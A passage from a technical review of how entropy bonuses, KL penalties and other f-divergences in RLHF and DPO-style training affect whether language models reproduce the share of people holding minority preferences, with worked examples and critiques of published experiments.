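Counting strings also distorts the shares of opinions among fluent answers. Suppose people like tea and coffee equally and the reference policy recommends each half the time, but there are 1,000 ways to recommend tea and 10 to recommend coffee. If every wording earns the same reward, the entropy objective makes all 1,010 equally likely, and the model recommends tea 99% of the time. A KL penalty would leave the split at 50/50. The matching theorem is true of strings, but it extends to opinions only when each opinion has the same number of wordings, as when the answer is a single letter.

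Ziegler and colleagues had already found that an entropy bonus could not replace the KL penalty, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found much the same with newer methods in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Longer responses have more entropy, so they divided the bonus by length to keep the models from increasing it by writing more. At the learning rate that suited the KL penalty, every model with an entropy bonus overoptimised, whatever the bonus's size. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved, but about as much as it did with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point.

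Çağatan and Akgün also found that entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the runs that failed. They ran each setting once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance. Their length-adjusted bonus also differs slightly from the objective in Xiao and colleagues' theorem. Still, the rise in entropy fits the string-counting argument, since a policy can raise its entropy by shifting probability to the enormous number of possible bad strings.

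### Freeing only the responses that the reference policy finds likely

Xiao and colleagues' repair is a conditional version. It sets a threshold, here written τ, on the reference policy's probability:

- for a response with π_ref(y) ≥ τ, the policy receives r(y) − ln π(y);
- for a response with π_ref(y) < τ, it receives r(y) − ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Likely responses thus get the entropy term, and unlikely ones get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. In the target, a response's probability is proportional to exp r(y) if it is above the threshold and to π_ref(y) exp r(y) if it is below. The relative probabilities of responses above the threshold therefore match the reward model for any value of τ.

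With a 90/10 reference policy and τ = 0.05, both answers are above the threshold and the split is 80/20. With τ = 0.2, answer B falls below the threshold. The odds become 4 to 0.1, and B gets 2.4%, slightly less than the 2.7% it gets under a plain KL penalty at β = 1. The guarantee covers only answers that the reference policy already gives fairly often. The KL penalty most reduces the share of minority views that the reference policy rarely produces, and the conditional version does not help with this.

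The paper defines the threshold for whole responses, but its experiments almost certainly applied it to individual tokens. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the conditional models' responses averaged more than 200 tokens. For a 200-token response to have a probability of 0.1, its tokens would need a typical probability of nearly 99%, but the models' perplexities of 5 or 6 imply something closer to 18%. The three thresholds produced clearly different models, whereas if they had applied to whole responses, almost none would have passed and all three would have trained the same model as the KL penalty.

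This matters because the theorem is about whole responses. With a threshold on tokens, the target is proportional to exp r(y) multiplied by the reference probabilities of the response's unlikely tokens. The ratio of two responses' probabilities matches the reward model only if those products are equal. If the majority's answer contains one word with a reference probability of 0.01, and the other answer has no unlikely words, the majority's answer drops from 80% to about 4%.

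### How well the conditional version matched the reward model

The experiments used a public dataset of human comparisons with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. Xiao and colleagues used 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. To score the results, they introduced the preference matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and calculated each one's share of the pair's total probability under the policy. They then calculated the KL divergence from these shares to the ones the reward model implies, and averaged it over prompts.

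A score of zero means a perfect match. If the reward model implies an 80/20 split between answers A and B, a policy that always answers A scores 0.22, and so does a policy that chooses each answer half the time. A policy that always answers B scores 1.61. The table gives the results for the KL penalty and for the best of the three thresholds.

| Model | β | KL penalty | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
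| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The 29% and 41% improvements in the abstract are for Llama at β = 1 and OPT at β = 0.1. The conditional version is better in every row, so the improvement looks real, but the remaining distance is large. Llama's 1.57 is about what a policy would score if it always gave the minority's answer to questions with an 80/20 split. The measure is also not very sensitive to the failure it was meant to expose, since a policy that collapses completely onto an 80% majority scores only 0.22.

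The baseline at β = 1 was weak because RLHF had barely changed the model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.01 on Llama and rounded to 0.00 on OPT. At β = 0.1, where Llama moved further from the reference policy, the conditional version's advantage shrank to 13%. An ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.1 scored slightly better than the conditional version at β = 1 (1.53 against 1.57, where lower is better).

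That last comparison may be unfair because the target preferences may have changed as well. Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by β before using it. If they also did this when computing the divergence, as their definitions suggest, then at β = 0.1 the target for a pair with an 80/20 preference split was about a million to one. A lower divergence would then mean better agreement with these exaggerated preferences, and the 41% improvement on OPT would be weak evidence that the model reproduces minority preferences better.

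The conditional models also wrote much longer responses. At β = 1, Llama's average length rose from 108 tokens with the KL penalty to 254 with the best threshold, while its reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The fall is surprising for a method that rewards entropy, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. But entropies this small must be averages per token. Multiplied by length, they give about 113 nats per response with the KL penalty and 201 with the conditional version. The objective rewards entropy per response, which rose because the responses got longer. Length may also have improved the divergence. Averages of around 255 tokens suggest that most responses ran to the same limit, which would remove the differences in length that may make sampled pairs so lopsided.

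These results all concern preference matching. The comparison used the reward model as its standard and included no survey of people, and groups do not disagree on most prompts in a general chat dataset. Xiao and colleagues say that matching is needed only where there is no single correct answer, but their experiments applied it to every prompt.

### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

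Slocum and colleagues call their method Soft Preference Learning. It weights entropy by α and cross-entropy by β:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

Writing out the two entropies and collecting everything inside one logarithm gives

J(π) = −α Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)) ].

As with the KL penalty, the maximum is the distribution proportional to the denominator:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

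For two answers, the trained policy's odds are the people's odds to the power 1/α times the reference policy's odds to the power β/α. Setting α = β gives the KL penalty, and α = 1 with β = 0 gives preference matching RLHF. The paper's appendix ends with this formula, although it has the wrong sign on the reference policy partway through the derivation. The table shows answer A's share when people split 80/20.

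| α | β | 50/50 reference | 90/10 reference | 10/90 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.99999% | 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 92% | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds of 9 from the reference policy that favors A 90/10 shrink to 9^0.1 ≈ 1.25. If people prefer A 80/20, multiplying their odds of 4 by 1.25 gives a trained policy that splits 83/17. If the reference policy favors B 90/10 instead, dividing by 1.25 gives 76/24. Slocum and colleagues say that α = 1 recovers proportional representation, but this is only approximately true when the reference policy is uneven, and the error is largest near an even split. If people divide 51/49, the same two reference policies give A 56% and 46%. The reference policy can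 still change which answer gets the majority, but A's share stays within a few points of 51%, whereas a KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives 93% and 14%.

### Training on comparisons directly

Soft Preference Learning also has a version that skips the reward model. By the same derivation as DPO's, the policy learns from labelled pairs through

P(A over B) = σ( α ln [π(A) / π(B)] − β ln [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] ).

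The loss differs from DPO's only in using α instead of β as the coefficient on the policy's log-ratio. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same loss but uses it for the opposite purpose, setting the entropy weight below β to make the model's output less varied.

With β = 0 and α = 1, the reference policy drops out and a perfect fit to 80/20 labels gives an 80/20 policy. This provides the DPO counterpart of preference matching RLHF that Xiao and colleagues had listed as future work. Çağatan and Akgün derive the same expression for general α and point out that it is the core of SimPO, a popular method that needs no reference policy. SimPO also adds a fixed margin between preferred and rejected responses and divides each log-probability by the response's length.

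Dividing by length improves the text but prevents the model's probabilities from matching the split in preferences. For two responses of 100 tokens each, with α = 1 and no margin, fitting 80/20 labels requires a log-ratio of 100 × ln 4, or about 139, whereas matching the split requires only ln 4, or about 1.386. An entropy-based method can therefore still produce more severe collapse than an ordinary KL penalty.

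### Scaling whole sequences and scaling tokens

The usual way to get more varied text from a trained model is to raise its temperature. At each step, sampling at temperature t raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Soft Preference Learning makes a similar change during training, but to the probabilities of complete responses. Its target is the DPO target raised to the power β/α, so Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature.

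The two operations produce different results whenever some openings have more varied continuations than others. Suppose a model replies "Yes" 40% of the time. Otherwise it starts with "No", followed by "thanks" 70% of the time and "never" 30% of the time.

| Reply | Original | Token temperature 2 | Sequence temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thanks | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| Yes | 40% | 45% | 37% |
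| No never | 18% | 22% | 25% |

The token temperature flattens "No thanks" twice, once at each step, so "Yes" overtakes it. Scaling whole sequences keeps the original ranking, which Slocum and colleagues regard as an important advantage. However, it also raises the combined share of the two "No" replies from 60% to 63%, because that opinion is split between two wordings. In the example with 1,000 wordings for tea and 10 for coffee, the model recommends tea 91% of the time at a global temperature of 2, and 98% of the time at α = 1 with β = 0.1.

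Preserving the ranking does not guarantee readable text. A model might give one good response a probability of 90% and split the other 10% evenly among a million bad ones. At a sequence temperature of 2, the good response is still the most likely single output, but the bad ones together have 99.7% of the probability.

Yet Slocum and colleagues' models stayed mostly coherent at global temperatures far above 2. The most likely reason is that training starts from a fluent model and the loss compares only pairs of responses in the dataset, nearly all of them fluent, so nothing pushes the policy towards the nonsense that an exact solution would include. Çağatan and Akgün suggest a similar explanation for why SimPO works well on a fixed dataset while entropy bonuses fail when the model trains on its own samples. If this is right, the trained models don't closely match the formula for π*, and the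 shares in the table above are at best a rough guide to how they behave outside the training pairs.

### Variety, mathematics and calibration

Slocum and colleagues tested the comparison-based version on Mistral-7B, a small open model. For the chat experiments, they kept β at 0.1 and trained models with global temperatures from 1 (ordinary DPO) to 11. The models wrote 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The researchers measured variety by comparing numerical representations of the responses and by asking GPT-4o mini to rate how much the responses disagreed logically and how much their content differed. They also used three measures of quality, including win rates on a public chat benchmark.

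Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature in all nine combinations of a variety measure and a quality measure. With added sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens, it beat every alternative in six of the nine. Asked twice for a short story about a doctor, the DPO model named her Dr. Amelia both times. At a token temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of code and other languages, while at a global temperature of 2, the names and plots varied and the sentences were mostly coherent. Soft Preference Learning is less flexible, because each global temperature needs its own training run, whereas a user can change the token temperature at any time.

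In the mathematics experiments, a problem counted as solved if any of a model's 128 attempts was correct. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, DPO solved 48.8%, DPO at a token temperature of 1.1 solved 54.1%, and Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 1.1 solved 58.3%. Soft Preference Learning had a smaller advantage on hard problems from MATH, a more difficult set, where it solved 31.9%, compared with 28.0% for DPO and 30.6% for DPO at the best token temperature.

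Ordinary DPO remained better on medium problems and, with few attempts, on easy ones. Repetition explains much of the pattern, because 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 answers to a problem duplicated earlier ones. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 47% to 72%, while on an easy problem the success rate per attempt can fall a lot and the model can still solve it. With min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, the results were mixed, and DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems.

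These results show that the entropy weight can recover useful variety, but the mathematics tests reward a model for trying unpopular methods until one works. Opinion questions have no checker to pick out the right answer, and the user normally sees only one answer.

The calibration tests are closer to the two-answer example because the model answers with a single letter, so the number of wordings does not matter. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. DPO made the model less calibrated than it was before preference training on both MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Higher global temperatures reversed this and soon produced better calibration than the starting model's, with similar accuracy. Slightly raised temperatures also improved accuracy.

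So the entropy weight reduces overconfidence, as the formula predicts. But calibration compares a model's probabilities with the truth, and a model can be well calibrated about facts even if its answers to opinion questions don't resemble anybody's survey results. Slocum and colleagues did not run the same test on questions with known public splits, which would have directly measured how well the model matches a population.

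### The political test

The closest test was an appendix experiment with the Political Compass, an online test that asks people whether they agree with statements on economic and social questions. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 statements, and GPT-4o mini scored every response from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). For the median statement, the standard deviation of the scores was about the same for DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 and Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2, and lower for ordinary DPO.

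Like entropy, the standard deviation measures only variety, so a model that reversed the public's split would score the same as one that matched it. A model that split evenly between the two extremes would have the highest possible standard deviation. Some of the spread may also be an artefact of the scoring. In one published sample at a token temperature of 1.4, the response degenerates into disconnected words, yet the judge scored it as strong agreement.

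Soft Preference Learning's sample responses are more coherent, so the variation among them is more likely to reflect real differences in position. The paper concludes that models trained this way can represent a wider range of views in proportion to how common those views are. The experiment supports the claim about range but doesn't test the claim about proportion, because it includes no data on how common each view is among people.

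### Why the best settings stopped short of proportionality

Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best somewhere between α = β, which is ordinary DPO, and α = 1, where the theory predicts proportional shares. In the mathematics experiments, the useful global temperatures were 1.1 and 1.2. For a two-answer question with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the paper's formula implies that a model at a global temperature of 1.2 would still give the 80% majority's answer 99.999% of the time. At a temperature of 2, which they used for the stories and the political test, it would do so 99.9% of the time. Most of the paper's evidence therefore comes from models that, by this formula, would almost never give the 20% minority's answer.

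They suggest that noise in the comparisons is one reason, because a proportional model reproduces raters' errors along with their real differences. This is plausible for a chat dataset, where one response is often worse. It also means the best α for quality depends on how much of the disagreement is error, and a setting tuned on such data will sharpen real disagreements between groups just as much.

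In the formula, the ratio β/α sets how strongly the reference policy influences the target. The reference policy supplies fluency, but also an unwanted bias between opinions. At α = 1 and β = 0.1 its influence is weak, so it distorts the split in opinions only slightly but also does little to favour readable text. Raising β to 0.5 strengthens the preference for fluent sentences, but a population split 80/20 then comes out at 92/8 with the 90/10 reference policy and at 57/43 with the 10/90 one.

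## Penalties based on other divergences

The entropy methods had problems because they weakened the influence of the reference policy, which keeps text readable. Another approach keeps the reference policy but changes how the penalty measures distance from it. The KL divergence is one of many f-divergences, which differ sharply in how they penalize the policy for making an answer less likely. With a 50/50 reference policy and β = 0.1, the answer preferred by a 20% minority appears in about one response in a million under the KL penalty. Under other f-divergences, it appears in 3%, 9% or exactly 0% of responses.

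### The general optimum

Write u(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the reference policy's responses:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)).

Setting f(u) = u ln u gives the reverse KL of standard RLHF, and f(u) = −ln u gives the forward KL. To find the target distribution, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1:

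L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)) − λ(Σ π(y) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives r(y) − β f′(u(y)) − λ = 0, so

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

The value of λ depends on β, the reference policy and the rewards of all the responses. For the reverse KL, the inverse of f′ is an exponential, so λ becomes a common factor and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Only an exponential turns a shift into a common factor, so with any other f, λ has to stay inside the inverse, as it does in the formulas *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives for seven divergences.

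The ratio u(y) depends on the response only through its reward, and it never falls as the reward rises. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative proportions as in the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point this out for both directions of KL. So, unlike entropy penalties, these penalties do not favour an opinion just because it can be worded in more ways.

### Whether another divergence removes the bias

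Xiao and colleagues argue that no f-divergence removes the bias from the reference policy. But their formula for the optimum applies the inverse of f′ to r/β and omits λ, so adding a constant to every reward changes the result. Take f(u) = ½(u − 1)² with β = 1 and a reference policy split 50/50 between A and B. If A and B score 1.386 and 0, the formula gives A 70%. If both scores rise by ten, it gives A 53%. The correct share is 85% in both cases.

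Suppose the reference policy splits 90/10 between responses A and B, while people split 80/20. A has the higher reward, so the ratio u of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy is at least as large as B's. A's share therefore cannot fall below 90%, and no choice of divergence function f or penalty weight β gives 80/20.

An even reference policy does allow matching, but almost only with the reverse KL. With k answers, matching every possible split requires f′(kπ(y)) to equal ln π(y)/β plus a constant shared by all the answers. With three or more answers, two of the probabilities can vary independently, so f′ has to be a logarithm and the whole penalty has to be the reverse KL with a weight of 1. With exactly two answers, a few other functions also work, such as one with f′(u) = ln u + (u − 1)²/10 at β = 1, because the extra term is the same for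 both answers and cancels.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that the forward KL optimum can put probability on responses that the reference policy never produces, if those responses have the highest reward. This disproves a second claim, from Xiao and colleagues, that an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whichever f-divergence the penalty uses. If the reference policy never gave the majority's answer, the optimum under a forward KL penalty with β = 0.1 would give it 93% of the time. In practice, training would probably never reach this optimum, since a policy that starts from the reference never samples the answer and so never receives its reward.

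### Forward KL

For f(u) = −ln u, the derivative is −1/u, and the general formula becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ, GX-Chen and colleagues' name for the multiplier, has to exceed the highest reward. It usually needs a numerical search, but with two answers a quadratic is enough. Writing d for the reward gap and x for π(A),

d x² − (d − β) x − β π_ref(A) = 0.

With d = ln 4 and a 50/50 reference policy, the split between A and B is about 76/24 at β = 1, 96.5/3.5 at β = 0.1 and 99.6/0.4 at β = 0.01. When β is small, B's share is close to β π_ref(B)/d, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to β. Under the reverse KL, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces B's share from one in a million to less than one in 10⁶⁰.

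This decline is much gentler, but the minority's share of the answers falls in proportion to β rather than to the minority's size. At β = 0.1, a 20% minority gets 3.5% of the answers and a 1% minority gets 1.1%. A developer could set β to 0.74 to reproduce the 80/20 split, but a population split 99/1 would then get answers split about 93/7.

Zhang and Ba offer another explanation. A forward KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty applied to a reshaped reward, −β ln(Λ − r). In the running example at β = 0.1, the reshaping shrinks the gap between A and B from 1.386 to 0.33, which is the gap for a population split 58/42. The tenfold sharpening then applies to this smaller gap.

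People often call the forward KL "mass-covering" because it prevents the trained policy from giving zero probability to anything the reference policy produces. But it still allows a probability of 0.4%, and it covers only the reference policy's outputs, which may not resemble anyone's opinions.

GX-Chen and colleagues make the more basic objection that the usual labels for the two KL directions, such as "mode-seeking", matter mainly for policies too inflexible to fit their target. Changing the direction of the penalty changes the target, and the new target may be just as concentrated. They also prove that maximising reward under a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL from any fixed target, so the usual intuition about forward KL does not apply. In their simulation with two reward peaks, each direction produced two-peaked policies at some values of β and one-peaked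 ones at others.

The intuition is sound when the forward KL measures the distance from the desired distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with five answers, three of them correct, where the ideal policy gives the correct ones 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One imperfect policy has nearly these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives a single correct answer 88% of the time. Under the ordinary reverse KL penalty, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06. The forward KL from the ideal policy is 0.07 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so the first is better by this measure. Minimizing this divergence is a different objective from maximizing a reward with a forward KL penalty, and it requires knowing the ideal proportions.

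### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared penalty uses f(u) = ½(u − 1)². Its derivative is u − 1, so the optimum is linear in the reward. For two answers,

π(A) = π_ref(A) + π_ref(A) π_ref(B) d/β,

up to a maximum of 1. With the 50/50 reference policy A gets 84.7% at β = 1, and it reaches 100% at β = d/2 ≈ 0.69. Below that, B's probability is exactly zero. A reference policy that leans towards A brings this forward: the general threshold is π_ref(A) · d, which is 1.25 for the 90/10 reference policy.

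B's probability can fall to zero because the slope of f at u = 0 is only −1. Removing the last of that probability raises the penalty by a finite amount per unit, which a large enough reward gap can outweigh. The reverse KL has an infinite slope at zero, so B always keeps some probability. Formulas without a cut-off at zero can make B's probability negative here. Zhang and Ba's entry for chi-squared, which omits the factor of ½, gives A 223% and B −123% in the running example at β = 0.1.

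*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) adds the two penalties together, which gives f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u ln u. The KL term restores the infinite slope, which keeps B's probability above zero. This makes a DPO-style method possible, because DPO's derivation solves for the reward in terms of the policy, and a probability of zero would give only an upper limit on B's reward. With β = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, the minority gets about seven responses in a million under the combined penalty, compared with one in a million under KL alone.

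The table gives answer A's share for an 80/20 population and includes two more penalties. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from the two policies to their midpoint. The reversed chi-squared swaps the two policies, so f(u) = (u − 1)²/(2u). The penalties in the first five rows are scaled to be equal for the same small move away from the reference policy, which requires multiplying the usual definition of Jensen–Shannon by four. The mixture adds two penalties at full strength, so its penalty for that move is twice as large.

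| Penalty | 50/50, β = 1 | 50/50, β = 0.1 | 90/10, β = 1 | 90/10, β = 0.1 | 10/90, β = 1 | 10/90, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 80.0% | 99.9999% | 97.3% | 99.99999% | 30.8% | 99.999% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 78.1% | 99.97% | 96.5% | 99.995% | 40.0% | 99.9% |
| Forward KL | 75.6% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 44.2% | 93.6% |
| Reversed chi-squared | 72.3% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 46.4% | 82.9% |
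| Chi-squared | 84.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 67.0% | 99.9993% | 95.3% | 99.99997% | 17.0% | 92.4% |

The only entry equal to 80% is the already known case of the reverse KL with β = 1 and an even reference. When people are almost evenly split, the first five penalties give similar results as long as the policy stays near the reference. For example, a 51/49 population with a 50/50 reference and β = 0.1 gives a policy of about 60/40 under either direction of KL. The choice of divergence matters mainly when people clearly favor one side and β is small. In that case, the minority's share depends on how steeply f falls near zero. As β decreases, the share shrinks exponentially in 1/β under the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, in proportion to β under the forward KL, and in proportion to the square root of β under the reversed chi-squared.

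### Protection against a wrong reward

Developers use penalties mainly to limit overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it by using one large reward model in place of human labellers and training smaller reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from the reference, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A KL penalty helped about as much as stopping training early.

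*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. In that case, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it.

Suppose the reference policy has a 1/M³ chance of producing a response overrated by at least M. Responses overrated by at least 1,000 then have a total probability of one in a billion. A policy that moves 1% of its probability onto them gains about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Moving 0.01% onto responses overrated by at least a million gains about 100, with a KL divergence of 0.003. The gain grows with M, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare the response is. If the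 tail is thinner than exponential, that logarithm grows faster than M, and the penalty eventually exceeds the gain.

The chi-squared divergence of the first policy is about 50,000, because this penalty contains the ratio u itself and not its logarithm. More generally, writing e(y) for the error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π − average error under π_ref ≤ √(2 · D · variance of e under π_ref),

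where D is the chi-squared divergence. A limit on D therefore limits how much a policy can gain from errors, provided that their variance is finite. It is finite in this example, and it would be infinite if the tail were 1/M² or heavier. The catastrophic case may not describe current reward models: Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of open ones and found them consistent with light-tailed error.

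Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared penalty because a limited dataset leaves the reward uncertain for responses it hardly covers. They prove that their method earns nearly as much average reward as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. This does not guarantee that the policy reproduces the share of people who prefer each response, and on the 80/20 question the method's optimum at β = 0.1 is almost as one-sided as DPO's.

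The next table shows whether the penalties that protect better against reward model errors also match the groups' preferences better, at β = 0.1. The first column repeats the minority's share with a 50/50 reference policy. The second shows how often the optimal policy would give a particular bad response to a separate prompt. The reference policy gives that response one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 above every other response.

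| Penalty | 20% minority's answer | Overrated rare response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0001% | 99.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.03% | 99.995% |
| Forward KL | 3.5% | 95% |
| Reversed chi-squared | 9.4% | 84% |
| Chi-squared | 0% | 0.002% |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.0007% | 0.002% |
| Chi-squared plus forward KL | 4.0% | 0.002% |

None of the simple penalties both keeps a visible minority and stops the bad response from taking over. Chi-squared gives the best protection against the bad response but removes the minority altogether. The forward KL protects poorly because moving a tenth of the policy's probability onto a response incurs roughly the same penalty whether the reference policy produces that response once in a thousand times or once in a trillion. Once the error in a response's reward exceeds β, its rarity under the reference policy offers almost no protection.

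The last row suggests that protection and the minority's survival need not conflict. Protection depends on how f behaves when u is large, while the minority's survival depends on how f behaves when u is close to zero, and a penalty can be steep at both ends. Still, the penalty in the last row only keeps the minority visible, at 4%, which is far below 20%.

The chi-squared penalty protects against reward errors by holding down responses that the reference policy rarely produces, so it also holds down the opinions of groups that the reference policy underrepresents. If the reference policy gave an opinion once in a million times and 88% of people really preferred it to the alternative, its reward would be 2 higher than the alternative's. The penalty would still hold its probability at 0.002%, just as it would if the extra reward were an error.

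### Experiments with other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, brought f-divergences to DPO. The step from reward to loss is the same as before. λ drops out of the difference between two rewards, leaving

P(A over B) = σ( β f′(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β f′(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ).

Experiments on public preference data showed a trade-off between accuracy and variety. The reverse KL agreed best with held-out preferences, the forward KL gave the most varied responses, and Jensen–Shannon was nearly as accurate as the reverse KL, with somewhat more variety. Accuracy here means agreement with single labels, and a policy that always sides with the majority does well on that measure, so the result does not show which penalty reproduces a split in preferences.

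Later work has mostly moved to tasks with checkable answers. It measures accuracy in one attempt and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and neither measure involves groups of people. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, a method for such tasks. The initial model first answers every training prompt eight times. On prompts that it rarely gets right, training uses only the reward. On prompts that it nearly always gets right (at least six of eight attempts for one model, seven for another), training drops the reward and uses only a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon term, computed from the initial model's stored correct answers, so that the model keeps practicing what it could already do.

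They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries for the Bird benchmark, then tested the trained models on Bird, a related benchmark called Spider, and mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in 16 attempts for Bird and Spider, and an average over six mathematics sets with 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
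| Reward, no penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The direction of the KL made no real difference on the task the models were trained for. The other divergences did better on tasks outside training, where the reverse KL model lost a fifth of its mathematics score and the DPH-RL models lost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that the reverse KL is a primary cause of lost diversity. But their comparison changes more than the divergence, because the reverse KL baseline also seems to apply its penalty to every prompt and does not rehearse stored answers.

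An ablation supports this doubt. Applying both the Jensen–Shannon term and the reward to all the prompts raised the share of Bird problems solved in 16 attempts to 76.6%, above the initial model's. But single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 62.8% when the term and the reward were applied to separate groups of prompts and 58.5% with no penalty. Much of DPH-RL's success therefore comes from choosing where to apply the penalty. That choice has no obvious counterpart for opinions, since it depends on knowing which prompts the model already answers correctly.

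Zhang and Ba also found an advantage for the forward KL, in a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. Averaged over seven datasets, the model answered 42.3% of questions correctly with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL. The forward KL run also kept higher entropy for most of training. When they added a term that pushes probability away from the most likely tokens, the reverse KL run scored 42.5% and the forward KL run 42.4%. This suggests that the forward KL had helped by keeping the policy varied, which an entropy-like term can also do. However, the forward KL run used half the learning rate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The penalty also measured distance from a moving average of the policy, so the formulas for a fixed reference do not describe where training would end up.

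In another 2026 experiment, by contrast, the reverse KL mostly did better. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each direction of KL and measured the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts. The reverse KL scored higher on five of six tests, including MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (84.8% against 75.6%), and the 2024 AIME contest (32.2% against 22.3%). The forward KL scored higher on the 2025 AIME (18.9% against 11.8%). They suggest that the forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

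These differences may not be stable. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a rough average from the penalty, a change meant only to steady training, the reverse KL's score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 68.3%, behind the forward KL's 75.2%. This change affected the result more than the choice of divergence did. The uncertainties they report come from resampling a trained model's answers and leave out variation between training runs.

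## Changing the reward or the target distribution instead of the penalty

Instead of changing the penalty, a developer can keep it and change the reward. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). To make the target equal some chosen distribution q, set the reward to

r(y) = β ln [q(y) / π_ref(y)].

The exponential turns this back into q(y)/π_ref(y), the reference policy cancels, and the objective reduces to −β KL(π ‖ q). This holds for every β and any q, provided q and the reference policy both give every response some probability. The penalty alone therefore does not determine whether the policy keeps a minority's answer.

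If the reference policy splits 90/10 and the developer wants 80/20, answer A needs a reward of β ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118β and answer B needs β ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693β. The minority's answer needs the higher reward because the reference policy gives it too rarely. With the 10/90 reference policy, A's reward has to be 3.58β higher than B's. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them makes A's reward 1.386 higher either way. The same method works for other f-divergences, with r(y) = β f′(q(y)/π_ref(y)). Under a forward KL penalty and the 90/10 reference, the rewards are −1.125β for A and −0.5β for B.

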